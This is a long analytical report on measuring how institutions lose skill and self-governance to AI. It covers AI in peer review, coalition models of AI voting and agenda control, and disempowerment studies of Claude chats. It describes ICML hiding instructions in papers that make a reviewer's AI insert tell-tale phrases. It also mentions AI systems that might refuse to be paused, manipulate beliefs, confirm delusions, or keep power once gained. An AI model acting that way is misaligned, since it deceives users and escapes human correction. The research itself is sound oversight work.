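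At the baseline rates, recovery is slightly faster than loss. People who delegate everything take about 92 steps to fall from a skill level of 0.8 to 0.05. If they then stop using AI completely, they return to 0.8 in about 82 steps.

In the model, people remain dependent mainly because the AI is still available and better than they are, so they have no reason to practise. An institution that could withdraw its AI would recover, but it would have to accept poor work until then. The accounting firm's staff had lost the ability to do one task by hand, but with help from outside experts they were doing it again within about two years.

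That help corresponds to ε, the ability to relearn from nothing, which the paper links to training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Schools teach algebra to many pupils who arrive unable to do it, so starting from nothing is no great obstacle while there are teachers. A profession could therefore check its risk of irreversible loss by counting the people who can still teach the work without AI.

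## Scientific peer review: a self-governing institution that uses AI

In scientific peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Reviewers have adopted AI quickly, and part of the evidence is public. The best data come from machine-learning conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), keeps the reviews of every paper online, including rejected papers.

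### How researchers govern reviewing

Peer review is an unusually clear case of self-governance because the people who write the papers also judge them and decide how to judge them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its 76,159 authors submitted 24,661 papers, and 17,886 reviewers assessed them. Many reviewers were authors who had to review in return for submitting. About 1,700 area chairs, also researchers, oversaw the reviewers and recommended decisions.

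Researchers can also change the rules. ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. For 2026 it offered two policies. One kept the ban, and the other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the idea came from the program chairs and several senior researchers, who then surveyed past reviewers. The two surveys drew only 150 and 74 responses, so ordinary members had limited influence on the design, though they had more say over how it applied to them. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of papers. No reviewer who preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

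Other venues have set different rules. Some conferences ban AI from reviewing altogether, while the journals *Nature* and *PNAS* let reviewers use it to improve their language. In 2025 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also let reviewers use it to understand unfamiliar concepts. ICLR 2026 allowed most uses if reviewers disclosed them and took responsibility for the result.

When Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers, about half said they had used AI. Of these, 74% had used it to polish their writing and 67% to understand the paper. Some conference organizers also supply AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review and produced them all in less than a day.

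### How much of the text AI writes

One way to detect AI text is to count words. If H(w) is how often people use a word w in reviews, and A(w) is how often AI uses it, a batch of reviews in which AI wrote a share α of the text should use the word at the rate

αA(w) + (1 − α)H(w)

Suppose "commendable" makes up 1 in 10,000 words in human reviews and 11 in 10,000 in AI reviews. If it makes up 3 in 10,000 words in a new batch of reviews, AI probably wrote about 20% of the text. The real method combines many words and finds the AI-written share, α, that fits them best. It is more reliable for thousands of reviews together than for one review, which may contain only a few hundred words.

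A second method trains a classifier on examples of human and AI writing. The detection company Pangram applied one to all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, after a researcher suspicious of the reviews he had received offered a reward for the analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

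| Reviews | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several conferences, published 2024 | Share of text that AI wrote or substantially changed | 6.5–16.9% |
| ICLR 2025 | Reviews with more than 15% AI text | 27% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews that AI wrote entirely | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | Over 50% |
| ICML 2026, AI banned | Reviews not classed as human-written | 48% |
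| ICML 2026, limited use allowed | Reviews not classed as human-written | 63% |

These figures count different things, so they don't form a single trend. Comparisons that use a single method are safer. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), the source of the ICLR 2025 figure, found in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that it had nearly doubled in a year. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) also found a rise every year from 2022 to 2025. Its detector made no mistakes on reviews from 2021, but it was trained on those reviews, so its accuracy on later ones is less certain.

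Pangram's classifier rarely labels human writing as AI-generated. Emi gives an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would produce only about eight false accusations among 75,800 human reviews. It is harder to distinguish a review that AI wrote from one that a person wrote and AI polished. Pangram checked its classifier on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so hardly any of them could have been polished by a chatbot. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested popular detectors on more than 50,000 reviews and found that the detectors labelled a substantial fraction of polished reviews as AI-generated.

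Estimates of how many reviews AI wrote entirely depend on the detector. For reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed 5% as fully AI-generated and 61% as AI-refined, while Pangram's classifier put 24% and 32% in those categories. Both sets of results suggest that AI was involved in most reviews (66% and 56%), but the well-known finding that AI wrote a fifth of them entirely is much less certain.

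### A trial in which AI improved reviews

AI can also help people review better. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 of a system that gave reviewers feedback based on their reviews and the papers. The system prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed out passages that already answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks, but it did not suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

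The researchers chose half of the 44,831 reviews at random to receive feedback, and 18,946 did. Reviewers revised 27% of these, compared with 9% of the reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This figure overstates the average benefit, because the 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Authors' replies to reviewers were also 6% longer in the feedback group. Acceptance rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a small difference that could be due to chance.

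The trial is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer. It did not test whether reviewers found more mistakes, or whether those who had received feedback later wrote better reviews without it.

### Scores, agreement and decisions

Sharma and colleagues compared AI-aided and human reviews of 10,945 ICLR papers that had received both. For papers written without detectable AI help, the AI-aided reviews gave scores about 0.24 points higher on a ten-point scale. This leniency was mostly toward weak papers. When the researchers had GPT-4o, an older model, write whole reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality.

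Area chairs used AI too, and Sharma and colleagues detected it in up to 49% of their summaries at ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, those with AI-aided summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. The chairs were probably not just following the AI, because GPT-4o recommended accepting far fewer papers than they did. But in both comparisons, people chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous anyway.

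Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the rules at ICML 2026. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, they switched 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

This rules out a large effect on scores, but the trial could have missed a small one because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram's classifier labelled 59% of reviews as human-written in the switched group and 37% in the other, a difference of 22 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a review's score by 0.2 points, the group averages would differ by only about 0.04, which is within the trial's margin of error. The leniency that Sharma and colleagues found equals about 0.13 points on ICML's scale, so the two studies don't conflict.

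AI may also make reviews more alike, and a second review adds little if it makes the same points as the first. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and found that their reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

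Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time, while the average AI score did so 71% of the time. This gap is limited evidence that human reviewers had better judgement, because area chairs may have discounted reviews they suspected of being AI-generated, and most of these papers probably had more human than AI scores to average.

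Newer AI systems may well review better than most people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. They also cite two other comparisons, which reached opposite conclusions. If their result holds, journals could make better decisions by relying more on AI, but they would still need people who could tell when an AI review was wrong or when an author had gamed it. Baumann and colleagues raised papers' AI scores by an average of 0.45 points by having AI rewrite them, without any new science.

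### Whether reviewers can still find serious errors

The share of text that AI writes is a poor measure of this ability, because a reviewer can find a fatal flaw in a proof and let AI write the paragraph about it, or miss the flaw in a review written without AI. Measuring the ability requires papers with known errors, and evidence from such papers is scarce. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

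That result suggests reviewers were missing serious errors before AI became common, but it would make a poor baseline. If almost nobody finds a flaw, the success rate can hardly fall, so a useful test would need errors that a fair share of reviewers catch. Suitable papers may already exist. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) inserted logical contradictions into conference papers to test AI review systems, and organizers could give similar papers to human reviewers.

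The available proxies for review quality are weak. ICML's area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but about half of the difference disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. An earlier experiment had found that padding a review with useless text raises its ratings. About three-quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it had improved their reviews, but another study found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their work.

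Researchers have measured the consistency of review decisions for longer. In 2014 NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A repeat in 2021 also found a lot of disagreement. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so they could serve as a baseline. But agreement would now be hard to interpret, because two committees that consulted the same AI might agree more often without either having read the papers more carefully.

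### Catching rule-breakers and rewriting the rules

ICML enforced its ban by hiding instructions in each paper's PDF where a human reader would not see them (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). If a reviewer gave the file to an AI system, the instructions told it to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They estimated the chance of even one false match among about 53,000 reviews at roughly 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged case.

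The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. The organizers deleted them and expelled 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of the offenders, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method was easy to evade and may have caught only the most careless offenders, mainly those who pasted in AI output unedited.

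In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, which excluded reviewers already caught, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI. About 11,300 reviewers worked under the ban, so if the survey is representative, about 2,400 broke it undetected and the organizers caught roughly one offender in six. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted using AI in at least one way it forbade. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

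The penalties were also manageable for ICML because it caught so few people. A conference can replace 795 reviews. But Pangram's estimates imply that about 25,000 of the reviews written under the ban involved AI, and ICML could hardly have discarded that many and still made its decisions on time. Its organizers could be in much the same position as the director of the licensing office, who has the right to switch the AI off but in practice can't.

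After the outcry over its 2026 reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to find suspicious cases, leave the decisions to area chairs, and penalize reviewers for false claims or invented references. It credited its public reviews with letting the community spot problems that are visible only across many reviews. Outsiders can't do this for journals that keep reviews confidential.

ICLR has since tightened its rules for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment. The rule is meant for enforcement, but it could also give ICLR a yearly record of what reviewers noticed before AI helped them. Some people will no doubt use AI to write the "original" as well, which the policy treats as misrepresentation.

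| Indicator | Evidence so far | Measured over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text written by AI | Several years of ICLR reviews, and ICML 2026 | Yes, with changing methods |
| Reviewers' ability to find serious errors | One inserted flaw, found in 1 of 79 reviews | No |
| Ability to enforce the rules | ICML 2026 caught perhaps one offender in six | No, one year only |
| Ability to revise the rules | ICML changed its policy for 2026 and ICLR for 2027 | The dates are public, but two changes are too few for a trend |

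The rule changes are evidence against the idea that machine-learning researchers have already lost control of peer review. They noticed a problem, argued about it, ran experiments and changed the rules within about a year. Enforcement looks weaker, and one year's results can't show whether it is improving. ICML could find out by repeating both the anonymous survey and a detection effort each year and checking whether it catches a larger or smaller share of offenders.

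### Growth in submissions as a rival explanation

Peer review was under strain before AI arrived. The committees that disagreed on a quarter of their decisions did so in 2014, and researchers were writing about "reviewer fatigue" by 2018. Submissions to ICML then rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, ICLR 2026 reviewers had two weeks to assess five papers. Tired reviewers on that schedule would write some poor reviews even without AI.

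Growth can lower the standard of reviewing even if nobody's workload increases. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI's 2026 conference roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, while the reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. That left about a third fewer papers per member than the year before, but most members were new to the committee. If many of the new members were inexperienced, average skill could have fallen without any individual reviewer becoming less skilled.

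The two explanations are hard to separate because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, and AI also makes papers quicker to write, which adds to the reviewers' load. ICML says generative AI has added to the large number of near-duplicate submissions, and has tightened its rules on them. NeurIPS found that 28% of submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, seemed to contain AI-generated text throughout.

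Growth in submissions probably better explains the strain that existed before 2023 and some of the later haste. It can't explain the difference in scores between AI-aided and human reviews of the same paper, although differences between the reviewers might. The randomized trials control for both, because their groups had comparable reviewers who faced the same growth in submissions. They found that AI feedback made reviews clearer without detectably changing decisions. But each trial covered only one round of reviewing, so neither could have shown whether relying on AI weakens reviewers' judgement over several years. To detect that, organizers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly on papers with known errors, and compare those who use AI heavily with those who carry a similar workload without it.

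## Proposed measures of human influence over decisions

The researchers who run ICML can still change its reviewing rules, but nobody has measured how much control they have or whether it is shrinking. Several recent proposals try to measure people's influence over decisions that involve AI. They differ mainly in what they count, from committee votes to remarks in a private chat.

### Decisive coalitions

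The proposal with the clearest mathematics comes from RAND, a nonprofit research institution. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a single decision. It measures control by identifying which combinations of people, AI systems, or both can settle a question by acting together.

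A group of voters is a decisive coalition if its members get their way whenever they agree, however everyone else votes. It is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that votes by majority, any three people form a minimal coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because any three of them would be enough. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

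Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which questions), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are human. They describe three ways in which people can lose control:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
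- AI agenda control: AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

### A committee of five

Suppose the licensing office has a policy committee of five people and abolishes two of the seats. The remaining three people have three minimal coalitions of two. Composition doesn't change, since every member is still human, but two people can now make decisions that used to take three.

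If the office gives the two seats to AI systems instead, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, so the change is visible only in their composition. Only one coalition is all human, six combine two people with one AI system, and three combine one person with both systems.

The AI systems gain more influence if they always vote alike, as they might if they ran on the same model. They then act as one voter with two votes, which leaves four minimal coalitions: the three people together, or the AI pair with any one person. A proposal can therefore pass when two of the three people oppose it. If each person and the AI pair voted at random, most of the people would be on the losing side in three votes out of eight, twice as often as if the two systems voted independently.

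The next table extends the example to other numbers of AI seats. Its last two columns assume that the AI systems always vote alike, and the final one also assumes that people vote at random.

| AI seats out of five | All-human minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions, counting the AI systems as one voter | How often the AI side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | n/a |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 88% |
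| 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The first AI seat eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, although a single AI member wins no more often than any person on the committee. The number of all-human coalitions therefore falls before control shifts, as a leading indicator should. But it would fall just as far in a committee that never gave AI a second seat, so it could also produce false alarms.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for important decisions. The example suggests that the wording of such a rule would matter greatly. With two AI seats, every majority includes at least one person, so the committee would meet a requirement for human involvement in every decision even though the two AI members need only one human ally. Requiring four votes out of five would force at least two people to agree, but the three people could then pass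 nothing without an AI vote. A better rule might require a majority of the human members as well as a majority of the committee.

### The end state

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of control ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The model's five-member committee reaches this point when AI systems that always vote alike hold three seats. The two remaining people can still vote but cannot change any outcome.

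Having only one minimal coalition doesn't by itself show that people have lost control to AI. A jury of twelve that must reach a unanimous verdict has exactly one, made up of all twelve jurors. An office whose director decides everything also has one, made up of the director alone. An evaluator would therefore need to check who belongs to each minimal coalition as well as how many there are.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be hard to reverse. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly. The second and third reasons fit the accounting firm's experience and the research on structural inertia. The first is more speculative and applies only if the AI systems also control the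 rules about who can vote. A legislature could abolish the licensing office's committee regardless of how the committee's members voted. The loss of human control would become irreversible only if the bodies able to overrule the committee had also lost control, or if nobody could do the committee's work without AI.

### When AI chooses the options

An AI system can control a decision without having a vote. Suppose a committee of five people can fund one of three projects: training for caseworkers, more inspections or a new phone line. The members rank the projects as follows.

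| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Training | Inspections | Phone line |
| Two | Inspections | Phone line | Training |
| One | Phone line | Training | Inspections |

A five-person committee is choosing one of three projects. A majority prefers training to inspections (3–2), inspections to the phone line (4–1), and the phone line to training (3–2). If the committee votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project that enters last always wins. An AI system that schedules the votes could therefore choose the winner. People would still hold all five seats, and the same ten three-member majorities would be possible, so a count of seats or votes would show no change.

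Preferences that form a cycle like this may be uncommon, and members who saw the problem could vote tactically. Leaving options out is a simpler way to influence the outcome, and it works whatever members prefer. If an AI system reduces ten proposals to a shortlist of two, the committee considers only one of the 45 possible pairs, and its members might all have preferred a proposal they never saw.

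The coalition model can represent this if the evaluator counts the AI as a participant. A proposal now needs a place on the shortlist and three votes, so each of the ten minimal coalitions has four members: three people and the AI. The AI belongs to all ten, so it can veto any proposal. But the evaluator has to know that the AI drew up the list and that nobody added to it. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people don't know which options the AI excluded.

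Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it offers. Committee members could similarly write down their options before they see the AI's list. If the list regularly omitted options that several members had thought of, they would have some evidence of agenda control. This check would still miss any good option that neither the members nor the AI had suggested.

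### Formal votes and real influence

The model is easiest to apply to bodies with written voting rules, but formal power can understate or overstate real influence. At ICML, reviewers only advise, so formally they don't belong to any decisive coalition, but their scores clearly influence which papers the conference accepts. In the licensing office, each caseworker is formally the sole decision-maker on an application, before and after the office adopts the AI system. That one-person coalition stays 100% human even if the caseworker approves every draft without reading it.

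To detect such changes, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret for the same reason as the licensing office's correction log: it falls whether the drafts improve or the checking gets worse. Decision time has a similar problem, since a good draft should save time. The range of decisions the AI handles is easier to record, but it measures how much is at stake, not whether people are still in control.

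Coalitions are also hard to observe where there are no written rules. To learn whether three people can overrule the other two, an observer has to see them disagree. If a committee votes unanimously 95 times out of 100, the observer can learn who can outvote whom from only the other five votes. Many institutions rarely vote, and a director who consults four deputies may follow one of them almost every time with no written record of it.

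Evaluators may also find it hard to tell whether two voters are independent. Two AI systems might agree on 95% of cases because they share a model or because most cases are easy, so an evaluator would have to compare them on disputed cases. Similarly, if all five members of a committee follow the same AI assistant's advice, they count as five human voters but act much like one.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making when institutions use it. Such an audit would probably have to examine how people use a system as well as what the rules allow. For now, the coalition metrics are well suited to recording formal transfers of power, which institutions can document as they happen.

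### Economy-wide indicators and single scores

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies. Their economic measures include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. For culture, they would track how much popular content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI have become. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security.

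Researchers can already calculate some of these measures, such as the complexity of laws, which can be measured from published texts. However, laws can become more complex for many reasons besides AI. Other measures, such as AI's share of income, need new data because national accounts do not report it separately. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers similar indicators and related news.

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger objects to adoption counts because widespread use of AI may help people or weaken them. This objection applies to all of these measures. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-authored, lists telling the two apart as a research priority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, even for military AI alone, and warns that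 small losses of control might go undetected until people had already ceded authority.

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure how much influence some groups of people, such as technology companies, have over others, such as the public. It would combine the resources a group has, the ways it can use them, the behaviour it can affect and how likely it is to succeed. Under the proposal, experts would choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and discussion, so there are no measurements yet. The index could reveal that an agency had become subordinate to its software vendor, which a count of human and AI votes would miss. But a single combined figure might stay level while one part improved and another got worse.

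*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a single score for human influence, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The paper acknowledges that the score does not specify how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has moderate influence or that a few people have nearly all of it. The score also describes only the present. The paper counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it.

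Other researchers define influence by what a person can achieve. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person who takes advice from an AI system. Slightly simplified, its index is

disempowerment = what the person could originally have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the AI's advice

Suppose a caseworker originally decided 90 of every 100 cases correctly without help. With AI advice she gets 95 right, so the index is −5, which means she does better than before. If the advice later deteriorates and she gets only 70 right, the index rises to 20. By then she might get only 60 right alone, so comparing her aided score with her current unaided score would make the AI look helpful. The index avoids that mistake by using her original score as the baseline. But it can miss a loss of skill while the advice is good, because it would stay at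 −5 even if her unaided score had fallen to 60.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops measures of human power that AI systems could try to increase. It does not investigate people's ability to influence what other people can achieve, which is a large part of what happens in any institution. It also warns that an AI system pursuing the proposed objective might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. Krueger similarly doubts that formal measures of power necessarily make good goals for an AI. His example is an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could in principle do anything, but isn't particularly empowered.

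### Conversations with Claude

The largest set of observations comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, a person who values a local forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view and they send it anyway, their action conflicts with their values. The public body that receives the comment is also misinformed about what people think, so one conversation can affect an institution.

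Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what users truly value or what they do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirms a user's delusion or a user asks it to make all their decisions. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude wrote.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
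|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

The severe cases are rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000 cases daily. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* describes the 1-in-1,300 figure as signs of reality distortion, although the figure measures only the potential for distortion. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect harm only if users mentioned it in the same conversation.

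One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the study probably missed some cases. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They have published their prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

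### Whether disempowerment is increasing

To measure change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated interactions because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, and a week of conversations can't show a trend. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer, then declined toward the end of the period.

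The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued for several months. Conversations about sensitive subjects became more common, but this explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

Changes in who gives ratings could explain much of the rest. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations. The disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number of such conversations hasn't changed. The researchers raise this possibility and don't claim to know the cause. The trend is weak evidence that people are losing influence, but it is a good reason to repeat the study on ordinary conversations.

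Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than average. The same was true when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but they gave lower ratings than average to conversations in which they regretted an action. An institution that judged its AI system by user satisfaction could therefore miss some kinds of harm or mistake them for success.

A larger limitation for institutions is that the study examined single conversations rather than following users over time, and it excluded most loss of skill. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS would not count unless it affected someone's ability to understand the world or act on their values. The study might therefore miss a caseworker who gets accurate, polite drafts every day for five years and can no longer decide a case alone.

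Outside researchers are starting to get access to similar data. In a pilot, Anthropic analyzed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each of Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR. The pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it would not have covered an agency that used Claude through a business account.

### Signs inside an institution

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo proposes five observable signs of lost capacity. They are closer to an agency's daily work than GDP or chat logs are, but several could move in the opposite direction from the one expected.

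The first measure is the time people take to decide divided by the time an AI system takes to make a recommendation. Sahoo expects this ratio to rise as capacity erodes. If caseworkers take 60 minutes and the AI takes one, the ratio is 60. A faster AI that takes 30 seconds would double the ratio to 120, even if the caseworkers worked exactly as before. If the caseworkers then began approving the AI's recommendations after two minutes without reading them, the ratio would fall to 4, which would look like recovery.

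Sahoo also proposes comparing how long experts stay in prevention jobs and in crisis-response jobs, and treating falling tenure in prevention as a warning. Many agencies already have the personnel records for this. But an office that stops hiring can look healthier on this measure. If ten employees have been there for one, two, three and so on up to ten years, their median tenure is 5.5 years. After three years without hiring or departures, it is 8.5 years, although the office has trained nobody in that time. Tenure is therefore useful only alongside the number of recruits.

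A third sign is how often people challenge AI recommendations, which is as ambiguous as the override rate. A fourth is how well institutions can coordinate without AI. Testing this would require switching the AI off. The last is a drift of policy toward aims the public never endorsed. To measure that drift, people would have to agree on what the public had endorsed, and elections change policy too.

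The paper offers a study of the US federal budget as validation. It reports that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. It also reports that prevention's share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%, which can't be right because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year. The percentages are probably shares of prevention and crisis spending combined, which would put the total for both at about $175 billion in each year. The budget figures measure money, not skill, and most of the period predates widespread use of generative AI. The study tests none of the five signs, and Sahoo lists analysing all of them as future work.

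Krueger's suggestions are less formal but easier to try. One is to test whether people can predict what an AI system will do. He contrasts an artist who can realize a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results, which is more like curating. The licensing office could ask caseworkers to predict each decision before opening the draft. If the system approves 80% of applications, a caseworker who always guessed "approve" would be right 80% of the time, so only accuracy above that level would show any understanding. Even a caseworker with a perfect score might not be able to tell when the system was wrong.

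Another suggestion is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. This is easy to do, but the accountants who lost a skill by relying on their software reported no worries while they were using it. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey in which people reported related signs of mental dependence on AI. The post concludes that researchers should next test whether people can challenge AI output or complete tasks without it.

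Krueger's proposal to send reviewers examples they should flag comes closest to measuring real influence, since a reviewer who can't recognize a bad decision can't reliably prevent one. A commenter on Krueger's post points out that these planted errors tend to represent failures somebody has already thought of, and that an institution may fail to act on an error even after its staff catch it. For example, managers might respond slowly or avoid admitting a mistake for fear of being held liable.

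### What data exist

Nobody appears to have compared any of these measures with an institution's later loss of capacity or self-governance. The available data differ widely.

| Proposal | What it counts | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Boudreaux | Who can settle a decision | A formal model, with audits in development |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI's role in the economy, culture and politics | Partial, with no baseline for many measures |
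| AI Power Disparity Index | One group's power over another | None, because experts have yet to choose the indicators |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of disempowerment in single conversations | 1.5 million conversations from one week, and a year of user ratings |
| Sahoo | Speed, tenure, coordination, challenges and policy drift | Personnel records exist, but no test of the five signs |
| Krueger | Prediction, self-reports and planted errors | Scattered results, such as one inserted flaw that 1 of 79 peer reviews caught |

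Coalition counts are probably the easiest of these measures to test on past cases. Charters, voting rules and membership lists survive for many institutions, so a researcher could calculate who was able to settle decisions in the years before an institution lost control of its affairs. Researchers could also measure tenure where personnel records exist. No such archive exists for conversations with AI or planted errors, so institutions that want to know whether these measures give early warning will have to start collecting the data before any loss occurs.

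## City takeovers and democratic breakdown: what came before the loss of self-government

Cities and countries sometimes lose self-government on a known date. Governors of Michigan have handed the powers of elected city officials to appointed managers, and some countries have gone from democracy to autocracy within a year. AI caused none of these losses, but they allow a test that researchers can't yet run on institutions using AI. Researchers can take indicators recorded before the losses and check how many losses they signalled, how early, and how often they gave false warnings.

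### How Michigan takes over a city

Under a 1990 law, Michigan could declare a financial emergency in a city and appoint someone to run its finances. A 2011 law gave these emergency managers wider powers, including the power to change union contracts. Voters repealed it in November 2012, and the legislature passed a replacement the next month.

The replacement law lists events that let the state begin a review, such as a missed payroll, a missed pension payment or a request from the city council. The state treasurer can also begin one because of other signs of financial stress. A review team then examines the city's books, and the governor decides whether there is an emergency. If there is, the options are an emergency manager, an agreement with the state that leaves elected officials in charge, mediation with creditors, or bankruptcy.

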